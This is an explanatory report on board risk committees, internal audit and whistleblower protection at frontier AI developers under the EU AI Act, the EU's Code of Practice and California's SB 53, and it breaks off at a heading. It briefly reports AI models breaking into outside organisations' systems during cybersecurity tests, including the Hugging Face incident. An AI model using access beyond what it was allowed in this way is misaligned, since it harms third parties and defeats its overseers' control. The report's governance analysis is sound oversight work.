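# Board risk committees and whistleblower protection at frontier AI developers

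## Boards, whistleblowers and the developers of the most capable AI

A board risk committee is a standing group of company directors that oversees how the company manages risk. Whistleblower protection means the laws and company rules that shield people from punishment for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. Both come from ordinary corporate governance. Legislators and researchers now ask for them at the companies that build the most capable AI models, because a failure at one of these companies could badly hurt people with no connection to it. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, and some researchers fear that developers could lose control of one.

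Companies may follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code names a board committee as one suitable place for this oversight and lists whistleblower measures among its examples of a healthy risk culture. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

### The companies and the computing thresholds

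Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Almost any list of them includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and many also include Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. A statute needs a more precise test, and lawmakers in the European Union and California both chose the amount of computation used to train a model.

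The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations.

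That model would be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts by default as a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that category in an explainer on the Code (CSET (2025)), and all four have newer successors. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Most of its duties apply only to companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

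Both thresholds are crude tests of danger. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a new model just under a threshold may well be more dangerous than an old one above it. The thresholds are still useful because a developer knows the number of training operations before anyone has tested the model.

### What a board does, and what a committee adds

Executives run a company. They hire staff, set deadlines and, at an AI developer, decide when to release a model. The board appoints the chief executive, can replace senior executives, sets strategic priorities and decides how much risk the company may take on. In its position paper on risk governance, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) says that management should manage risk and the board should oversee that work. Directors therefore do not run safety tests, but they need to know whether the people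 who do are running them competently, and they need the power to act if not.

Countries organise board supervision differently. In the one-tier system, usual in the United States and Britain, executives and outside (non-executive) directors sit together on one board, so some of the people being supervised also help to supervise. The chief executive may also chair the board. In the two-tier system, of which Germany is the standard example, a management board runs the company, a separate supervisory board appoints and oversees it, and nobody may sit on both. The Code uses the phrase "management body in its supervisory function" to cover both systems. It means the directors who supervise management, whatever local law calls them.

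A board committee is a few directors who handle one part of the board's work, commonly audit, pay or risk, and report back to the full board. They can meet more often than the full board and read papers it has no time for. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard about Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing, lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, but the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board's nominations and governance committee.

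Board risk committees seem to be a recent development in the industry. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no public evidence that the leading developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, though he allowed that they might have had these without publicising them or under other names.

### The three lines model

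Large companies spread their risk work over many teams, so some teams duplicate each other's work and some risks have no owner. The usual remedy is the IIA's Three Lines Model, which most listed companies have adopted, according to Schuett. He had earlier recommended it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), partly because it would help directors oversee management. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies the model to an AI developer roughly as follows.

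| Line | Task | Who does it | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Builds and releases models, and takes the risks | Research team, under the head of research | Chief executive |
| Second | Advises on risk, monitors it and challenges the research team | Risk team under a chief risk officer, with legal, compliance, technical safety and security staff | Board or its risk committee |
| Third | Checks whether risk management is adequate and whether staff follow it | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Board or its audit committee |

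The check in the bottom row has a technical name, assurance. An outside auditor can provide it too.

The IIA counts a risk team, such as an AI developer's safety team, as part of management and "never fully independent", even if the team has the right to object to a launch and a direct line to the directors. Internal audit differs because it takes no management decisions, and because the board hires and fires its head and can meet that person without executives present. The IIA replaced its paper on the Three Lines Model in July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) name the board as the new text's primary audience.

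Boards need these arrangements because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they think the board would like to hear. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. He points to OpenAI in 2023, where directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett treats those reports with caution, and he does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

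### Three routes for a warning

Managers decide what information goes up through reporting lines. Whistleblowing is when someone learns of wrongdoing or serious danger at work and reports it to a person or body able to act on it, usually because the normal reporting line has failed or seems likely to. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes insist that the source of a damaging story is merely a disgruntled employee.

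Employees can report concerns within the company. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Microsoft's safety framework, the company's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. Under that passage, employees can raise concerns about the framework through existing channels, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation. Retaliation is any harm an employer does to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. An internal report is quick and keeps secrets inside the company, but the people who receive it also work there.

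A whistleblower can also report to an authority, such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Officials can demand documents and keep sensitive details confidential.

The last route is to go public, through a journalist or under the employee's own name. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge. He said that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026). Nobody can take back what has been published, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that trade secrets and the chance that someone will use the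 information to compromise safety or security both weigh against open disclosure. The report argues that a clear reporting process can serve those interests and accountability at once.

Real cases do not always fit one of these routes. Also in October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Such an organisation is neither the employer nor an authority, and telling it something in confidence is not publication. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, a member of Congress said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, while OpenAI said that its investigation had confirmed mishandling of sensitive information. In an opinion piece, *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin writes that the three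 received different and weak reasons in simultaneous meetings, and he suspects a pretext. OpenAI has not said what information they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were whistleblowers.

### Who knows, who decides and who bears the harm

The few employees who train and test a new model are the first to know what it can do. Outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them. In August 2026 Anthropic's own report, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers cannot properly measure or govern the risks of such in-house models because they cannot see them. It recommends that developers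 give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. Transformer goes further, arguing that whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public and regulators to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. That is too strong if outside auditors get real access, but auditors also start from what the company gives them.

The executives who decide on a release stand to gain from it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking investors ahead of stock-market listings while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Anthropic has since listed, and is expected to spend its first years as a public company asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's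 public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A company in that position needs revenue, and holding back a finished model delays that revenue.

Employees face the same pressure. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often also test it, and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes staff who censor themselves because everyone at the company gains from a launch or a higher share price, or because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement.

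Much of the harm would fall on people with no say in the decision. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during what Common Dreams describes as an internal cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

The argument from incentives has limits, because a disaster would drive away the developer's customers and bring lawsuits. Executives do sometimes hold back. OpenAI at first restricted the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, and an Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company could delay or withhold releases even at a commercial cost. The same Axios investigation, which NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* relays, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Several employees feared that their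 leaders would put growth first. Neither the assurance nor the fear shows what executives will do when a launch is at stake, which is a fair reason to want a check that does not depend on their good intentions. Many directors also hold shares or owe their seats to shareholders, so a board committee is likely to do more about missing information than about financial incentives.

### How a bad result gets lost

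A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, is two weeks from launching a new model. A tester has the model try to break into a simulated power-grid network, and it succeeds in 3 of 20 runs. Larkfield's safety framework requires extra safeguards before release if any run succeeds. The tester's team lead thinks the prompt gave too many hints, so he rewrites it and orders 20 more runs, all of which fail. He writes "no reliable capability" in his summary. The head of research shortens this to "cyber: passed", the chief executive approves the launch, and the board sees a slide with a row of green ticks.

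Nobody has lied, but the second batch proves little. If the new prompt made no difference and the model succeeds at the combined rate of both batches, 3 in 40 or 7.5%, there would still be about a one in five chance of twenty failures in a row (0.925^20 ≈ 0.21).

A risk committee could catch this if it required the chief risk officer to report every result above a threshold, including those that someone later explained away. It could also have internal audit compare a sample of summaries with the raw test logs. The directors would then see "3 of 20, then 0 of 20" instead of a tick on the slide, and could press for a delay and a larger test.

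If the committee has no such rule, or the risk officer leaves the result out, the tester can still use the reporting channel. She reads the launch document, sees that her three successes are missing, and writes to someone outside her chain of managers. Schuett suggests internal audit, since it does not answer to management. If nothing happens, she can turn to an authority. But she will probably write only if she expects to keep her job, and if Larkfield's channel runs through the head of research, her message goes to the same person who wrote "passed".

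## What the EU rules ask for, how binding they are, and why

No EU law requires AI developers to set up a board risk committee. The AI Act requires them to manage the risks of their most capable models, and the Code describes ways to do so, one of which involves a committee. By contrast, a separate directive already requires whistleblower protection, but it covers people who report breaches of the law, not everyone who reports a danger.

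### From the AI Act to the committee

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The article contains nothing about boards or internal organisation.

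Recital 114 comes closer. It gives examples of how a provider might assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risk-management policies "such as accountability and governance processes". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which are meant to spell out the duties in Article 55 and in Article 53 (on documentation and copyright). Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on such a code to show compliance until there is a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

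The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 as the legal basis for Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk. Signatories promise to define responsibilities clearly, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1, on defining responsibilities, asks signatories to assign the work of overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk in whatever way suits their structure.

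Under the second half of Measure 8.1, the Code presumes that a signatory has fulfilled the Measure if it meets four conditions, one for each kind of work. The oversight condition is met if a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more other suitable independent bodies are responsible for oversight. Small and medium-sized companies may give this responsibility primarily to a single director.

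Under this presumption, a company that meets all four conditions has fulfilled the Measure, but it can miss one without necessarily breaking the Measure. For example, a large signatory whose full board oversees systemic risk without a committee falls outside the presumption's wording. It can still argue that its arrangement is clear and suitable, because the general part of the Measure allows oversight by the board as a whole. Even a signatory with an excellent risk committee loses the presumption if its chief risk officer also runs product development, because the Code requires those two jobs to be separate.

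A developer can therefore do without a committee by declining to sign the Code, by signing and giving the work to another independent body, or by signing and defending its own arrangement.

### The separate duty to protect whistleblowers

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up reporting channels, and it forbids retaliation. Member states have written it into national law, and national courts and authorities enforce it whether or not a company has signed the Code.

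The Code adds a looser commitment in Measure 8.3, under which signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". It lists seven indicators of what that might look like, two of which directly concern whistleblowers. One is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. The other is that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory could in principle show a healthy risk culture by other means. A recital of the Code states that Measure 8.3 does not affect the obligations under the Directive and Article 87.

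The two texts also protect different reports. A tester might believe that her employer's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, even though the company has followed its safety framework and told the AI Office everything. The example in the Code is less binding on her employer than Article 87, but it would cover her if she went to the authorities, because she would be reporting a systemic risk. Article 87 would cover her only if she were reporting an infringement. She could often argue that weak safeguards breach the duty to mitigate risk in Article 55, but that duty is so general that she may find it hard to know in advance whether they do.

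### What signing gives a provider

*GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, describes the Code as voluntary and not legally binding, but also as the default means of demonstrating compliance. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and Article 55(2) of the Act reserves a legal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore overstates the Code's effect when it says EU regulators will assume that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

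Signatories benefit from knowing what standard the Commission will judge them by. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

A provider that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It may show compliance through other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but it must explain those methods to the Commission. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. Under the guidelines, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still end up explaining why it has no board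 committee.

The Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the Code. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act itself, or for refusing to hand over information, give access to a model for evaluation or carry out a corrective measure. To fine a signatory for poor board oversight, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and a missing risk committee would be evidence of that failure.

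OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's published list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

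### What the AI Office has enforced since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office alone enforces these provisions, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, so a company does not face 27 national regulators over the same model.

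Its formal powers are considerable. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists requests for documents, access to models for evaluation, orders to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

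The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluation and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Some press reports, including AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, combine the two, which makes the safety inquiry look wider than it may have been. As Mondaq describes them, neither set dealt with board oversight or whistleblowing.

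The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission asked both developers how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how they had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November 2026. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both, possibly in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information, and neither company has been fined.

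The case could depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development. Some lawyers conclude that models in testing fall outside the Act, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official quoted by the site said that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Alternatively, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

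Commitment 8 rests on Article 55, and signatories accept in the Code that they should manage systemic risk throughout development, both before and after release. If a court reads Article 55 more narrowly than the Code does, a board committee that reviews unreleased models would still be following the Code, but the AI Office would find it harder to penalise a company whose committee ignored unreleased models.

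Staffing may also limit enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With few staff, the office will probably look at accidents before it looks at how developers are organised.

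### How the text changed between November 2024 and July 2025

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs, independent experts selected by the AI Office, wrote three public drafts before the final text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders at about 1,000, including representatives of member states. Over the four versions, the provision for a risk committee became more flexible, and whistleblowing ceased to be a separate commitment.

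| Version | Board oversight | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A risk committee as an example of oversight by the board | Protection for whistleblowers, without a restatement of the Directive's main duties |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Commitment 14, with a chief risk officer, a risk or audit committee, and internal audit reporting to the responsible directors among its possible indicators | Commitment 18: channels and protection in line with the Directive, with six possible indicators |
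| Third draft, March 2025 | Commitment II.10: clear responsibilities at all levels, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture, with no indicators | Commitment II.13: no retaliation against workers who inform authorities about systemic risks, and a yearly notice about any AI Office mailbox |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Measure 8.1: a board committee or another suitable independent body as one condition of the presumption | Measure 8.3: whistleblower measures among the examples of a healthy risk culture |

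The December version was the most detailed on committees. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, proposed indicators that differed by company size. A large developer would appoint a chief risk officer with a well-staffed team. A group of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, would oversee risk management, helped by an internal audit function that reported directly to them. The directors would also see, at minimum, everything the company documented for the AI Office.

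The final Code has no such minimum for directors. It asks signatories to allocate "access to information and knowledge" to the people with assigned responsibilities, which would include a risk committee, but only in an amount appropriate to the risk. This is a loss for directors, who could have pointed to a fixed list if executives were slow to share a test result.

The chairs said they made the December changes in response to feedback. Stakeholders had asked for language that fitted different company structures, including companies without distinct boards and executive teams, and had suggested more robust oversight, such as internal audit. The chairs did not say which of these requests came from developers. The complaints they did attribute to developers were usually about requirements more burdensome than a committee. For example, developers feared that compulsory external assessment would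 turn into approval before release, and they objected to publishing their Model Reports, the documents that explain to the AI Office why a model's release is justified.

Various stakeholders wanted the Code to repeat the Directive's most important whistleblowing duties, and the December draft did so. It also suggested indicators such as a documented policy, anonymous reporting channels and records of how quickly the company answered each concern.

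Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) dropped nearly all of this. It removed the indicators throughout and replaced Commitment 18 with the short pledge against retaliation. Its opening statement describes the revision as streamlining, clarification and simplification, but gives no specific reason for cutting back the whistleblowing provisions.

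One likely reason is legal. Commitment 18 was meant to fulfil Article 87, but Article 56 provides for codes mainly on the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the final Code's objectives cover only those two articles. Repeating the Directive also added little for companies that already had to obey it. By July the drafters had placed whistleblowing under Commitment 8, whose legal basis is Article 55. Its purpose there is instead to help companies manage risk better by hearing about problems from their staff, whatever rights the Directive gives those staff.

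The final wording is broader than the March pledge in some respects. It covers "any person" rather than just workers, and it lists forms of retaliation such as lawsuits and negative evaluations. But not retaliating is now an example of a healthy risk culture rather than a commitment. A researcher whose employer demoted her after she contacted the AI Office could no longer say the employer had broken a commitment. She could cite the demotion as evidence of a poor risk culture, but she would have to rely on the Directive for protection.

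Some civil-society groups already thought the March draft had been weakened too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, told the AI Office that the draft's requirements had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act", and particularly criticised its limited transparency duties. Meta, by contrast, objected that the final text asked for too much.

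### Why regulators look to committees

The idea of a risk committee comes largely from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, EU policymakers concluded that many bank boards had not understood the complex products their firms were trading or known how much they stood to lose. Non-executive directors were often absent or unable to challenge executives, and risk teams were weak and not independent. Directive 2013/36/EU therefore required significant banks to set up a risk committee of non-executive directors. The rules have since become very detailed. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) has separate sections on how to set up committees, who should sit on them, how they should work, and what the risk and audit committees should each do.

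The comparison with AI developers is fair in that a few executives in both industries can take risks whose consequences fall on outsiders, and the directors meant to supervise them may not understand the product. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because a bank's risk committee can look at capital ratios and decades of loan losses, while an AI developer's committee has to judge test results for capabilities that may be only months old. Bank committees also work under supervisors with long experience of inspecting them, while the AI Office is just starting.

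The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer precedent. Its Article 41 requires the largest platforms and search engines to have a compliance function independent of their operations. The head of that function reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without its approval. The management body must review the company's approach to risk at least once a year. The Code's drafters took the term "management body" from established usage such as this article. But Article 41 does not require a board committee, so it is a stronger precedent for independent reporting to directors than for any particular way of organizing the board.

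Expert opinion was another reason. In a survey published in May 2023, Schuett and six colleagues sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts at AI developers, universities and civil-society organisations, and 51 replied. The statements were about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One statement was that these companies should have a board risk committee. On average, about 85% of respondents at least somewhat agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98% for each of the five most popular statements, which included risk assessments before release and outside audits of models, but not a board risk committee.

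The survey shows that the idea was part of a widely accepted package of practices well before the Code. It is weak evidence that committees work, because it went only to hand-picked invitees, just over half of them answered, and agreeing that a company should have a committee commits a respondent to nothing. It is also not fully independent of the Code, because Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the survey, later became a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the Code's governance provisions.

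### Does the Code read too much into Article 55?

Meta's general complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act can be made specific for Commitment 8. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risk, but it does not specify how they should organise themselves. EU legislators have written such rules elsewhere, requiring risk committees in banking law and an independent compliance function in the Digital Services Act. Within the AI Act itself, Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those used in areas such as hiring or medical devices) to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The articles on general-purpose models contain no such requirement. On this view, legislators left it out deliberately, and independent experts should not have filled the gap.

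Despite the omission, some clear division of responsibility seems to follow from Article 55 itself. At a company like the hypothetical Larkfield, where a worrying result appears in a test log but never reaches the board's slide, it is hard to claim that anyone is continuously assessing risk. Recital 114 gives governance processes as an example of how to mitigate systemic risk, so the legislators plainly thought the two were connected. Under Article 56, codes should also cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, and procedures need people to carry them out.

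The need for a board committee does not follow in the same way. A full board that meets often and reads the test results could do the same work, and a small company may need only one capable director. The step from clear responsibility to a committee rests on banking practice and expert judgement, and reasonable people could have chosen another model. The drafters seem to have accepted this, since they made the committee one way of meeting one condition of a presumption, in a voluntary code. The objection therefore mostly fails against the code, though it would succeed against a claim that Article 55 requires a risk committee.

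It could regain its force through enforcement. Developers have a real choice if the AI Office readily accepts other arrangements. But if the office treats every missing committee as a gap needing lengthy justification, most developers will set one up to avoid the argument, and a form of organisation that legislators left out of the Act will be almost compulsory. The office has not yet published a decision on Measure 8.1, and developers can easily avoid becoming the test case because a committee of existing directors costs them very little.

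## Setting up the board committee

A signatory that wants the benefit of the Code's presumption has to divide four jobs among directors, executives and auditors, and the board committee does only one of them. Under the Code, the company decides almost everything else about the committee, including who sits on it and whether it can stop a release.

### Measure 8.1, job by job

The Measure, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, "includes" four responsibilities. The first is oversight, which is the committee's job. The second is ownership, which means managing the risks themselves and running the response to a serious incident. The third is support and monitoring, which means helping the owners and keeping a check on them. The fourth is assurance, whose findings go to the directors. Under the Code's glossary, "includes" introduces a minimum, so a signatory can add responsibilities but cannot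 drop any of these four.

The company may divide the jobs among five levels, as suits its structure: the supervisory directors (or another suitable independent body), the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as internal audit, and external ones such as outside auditors. The Code lists both kinds of assurance provider only "if available", but the presumption has stricter conditions.

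| Job | Condition for the presumption | Relief for small and mid-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One director may have primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product, and who assign parts of the work to managers below them | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one member of top management who does not also run research or product | One member of top management, with no separation rule stated |
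| Assurance | A person such as a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit or an equivalent, and by outside checks as appropriate | The supervisory directors periodically assess the company's risk processes themselves |

The conditions on ownership and monitoring require two different people. At Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, the head of research would have to answer for the dangers of the models the research team builds, and could not leave them to the safety team. The chief risk officer, who monitors research, would have to be someone else, because otherwise they would be checking their own work. A chief scientist may understand a model's dangers better than anyone, but could not be the monitoring executive while directing research. The chief executive could not fill the role either, because they are responsible for both research and product.

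The monitoring executive must also belong to top management, so a head of safety two levels down would not qualify. But the Code does not specify who may dismiss this executive or set their pay. A chief risk officer could meet the requirement even if their job and pay depended entirely on a chief executive who wants to launch.

The relief for smaller firms depends on size, which is a poor guide to danger. Under the Commission's 2025 definition, a small mid-cap company has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A start-up with 100 staff, €2 billion in the bank and no revenue could qualify, even if it was training one of the most capable models in the world. As a partial safeguard, the Code applies the presumption only if the company meets the conditions "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, so the AI Office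 could argue that one part-time director is too little for a very dangerous model. Under the same wording, a large company should not be able to rely on a committee that does no real oversight.

### A new committee, the audit committee or an outside body

The Code mentions a risk committee and an audit committee as equally acceptable examples. Nearly every large listed company already has an audit committee, which is accustomed to working with internal auditors. In the United States, the law requires a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors and lets it hire advisers at the company's expense. A new risk committee has the same independence and power to hire advisers only if the board provides for them.

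At a company that mainly builds frontier models, a dedicated risk committee seems a better choice than giving the work to the audit committee, because severe AI risk is central to the business. Audit committee members are usually chosen for their knowledge of accounting, and financial reporting already takes up much of their time. They would have to divide their attention between quarterly results and evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The case for a dedicated committee is weaker at a conglomerate, where AI is one risk among many and directors may already sit on several committees. A company can also use both, with the audit committee supervising internal audit and the risk committee following up on what the auditors find about AI.

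A body outside the board can be more independent of shareholders than directors usually are. But it has only the information and powers the company agrees to give it, whereas directors have legal rights to see company records. The company may also be able to abolish it. Google dissolved an external advisory council on AI ethics in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. An outside body therefore needs a legal basis that executives cannot withdraw at will.

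The Code does not define a "suitable independent body". Its glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, but the condition on oversight does not use that term. A council of senior employees would not meet the glossary's definition. The AI Office would have to decide whether such a council could still count as a suitable independent body, though it is hard to see how people who work for the chief executive could be independent in any useful sense.

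### Who should sit on it

OpenAI began with executives on its committee and later removed them. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, led by the directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of safety and security teams, also joined. Two leading safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left the company, and Leike had accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that, given those criticisms, Altman's role in overseeing safety might attract scrutiny. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman.

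A company should avoid putting executives on the committee, because membership would give them a vote in judging their own work. It would also fit badly with the Code's expectation of a committee of the board "in its supervisory function". The argument for including executives is that they know what is going on inside the company, but the committee can invite the chief executive to answer questions and then ask them to leave before it decides.

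Under American stock-exchange rules, a director can own shares in the company and still count as independent of management, even though a delayed launch could cost that director a great deal of money. To reduce this conflict, a company could pay committee members in cash or choose people with no shares.

California took another approach when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must normally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. But a memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the directors and the members of the Safety and Security Committee to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. This rule gives a director a good answer to an investor who complains about a delay. It will be hard to enforce,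 though, because a director who wants an early launch can argue that the revenue pays for research that serves the mission.

The Code has no rule on committee members' expertise, but EU banking law requires members of a bank's risk committee to have the knowledge and skills to understand the bank's risk strategy fully. OpenAI has recruited specialists. It presented Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as a technical director for its board. OpenAI (2024) had earlier appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, for his knowledge of cybersecurity. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. On Anthropic's committee, Vas Narasimhan knows from the drug industry how a heavily regulated business tests dangerous products, and Chris Liddell comes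 from government, but neither is an AI researcher.

A specialist is more likely to ask how many times the testers ran a test, or whether someone changed the prompt. But frontier AI is a small field, so the specialist may be judging former colleagues. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, but he still wrote publicly, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. One or two specialists are probably enough, provided the other members have stood up to a chief executive before.

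### Advice, delay and veto

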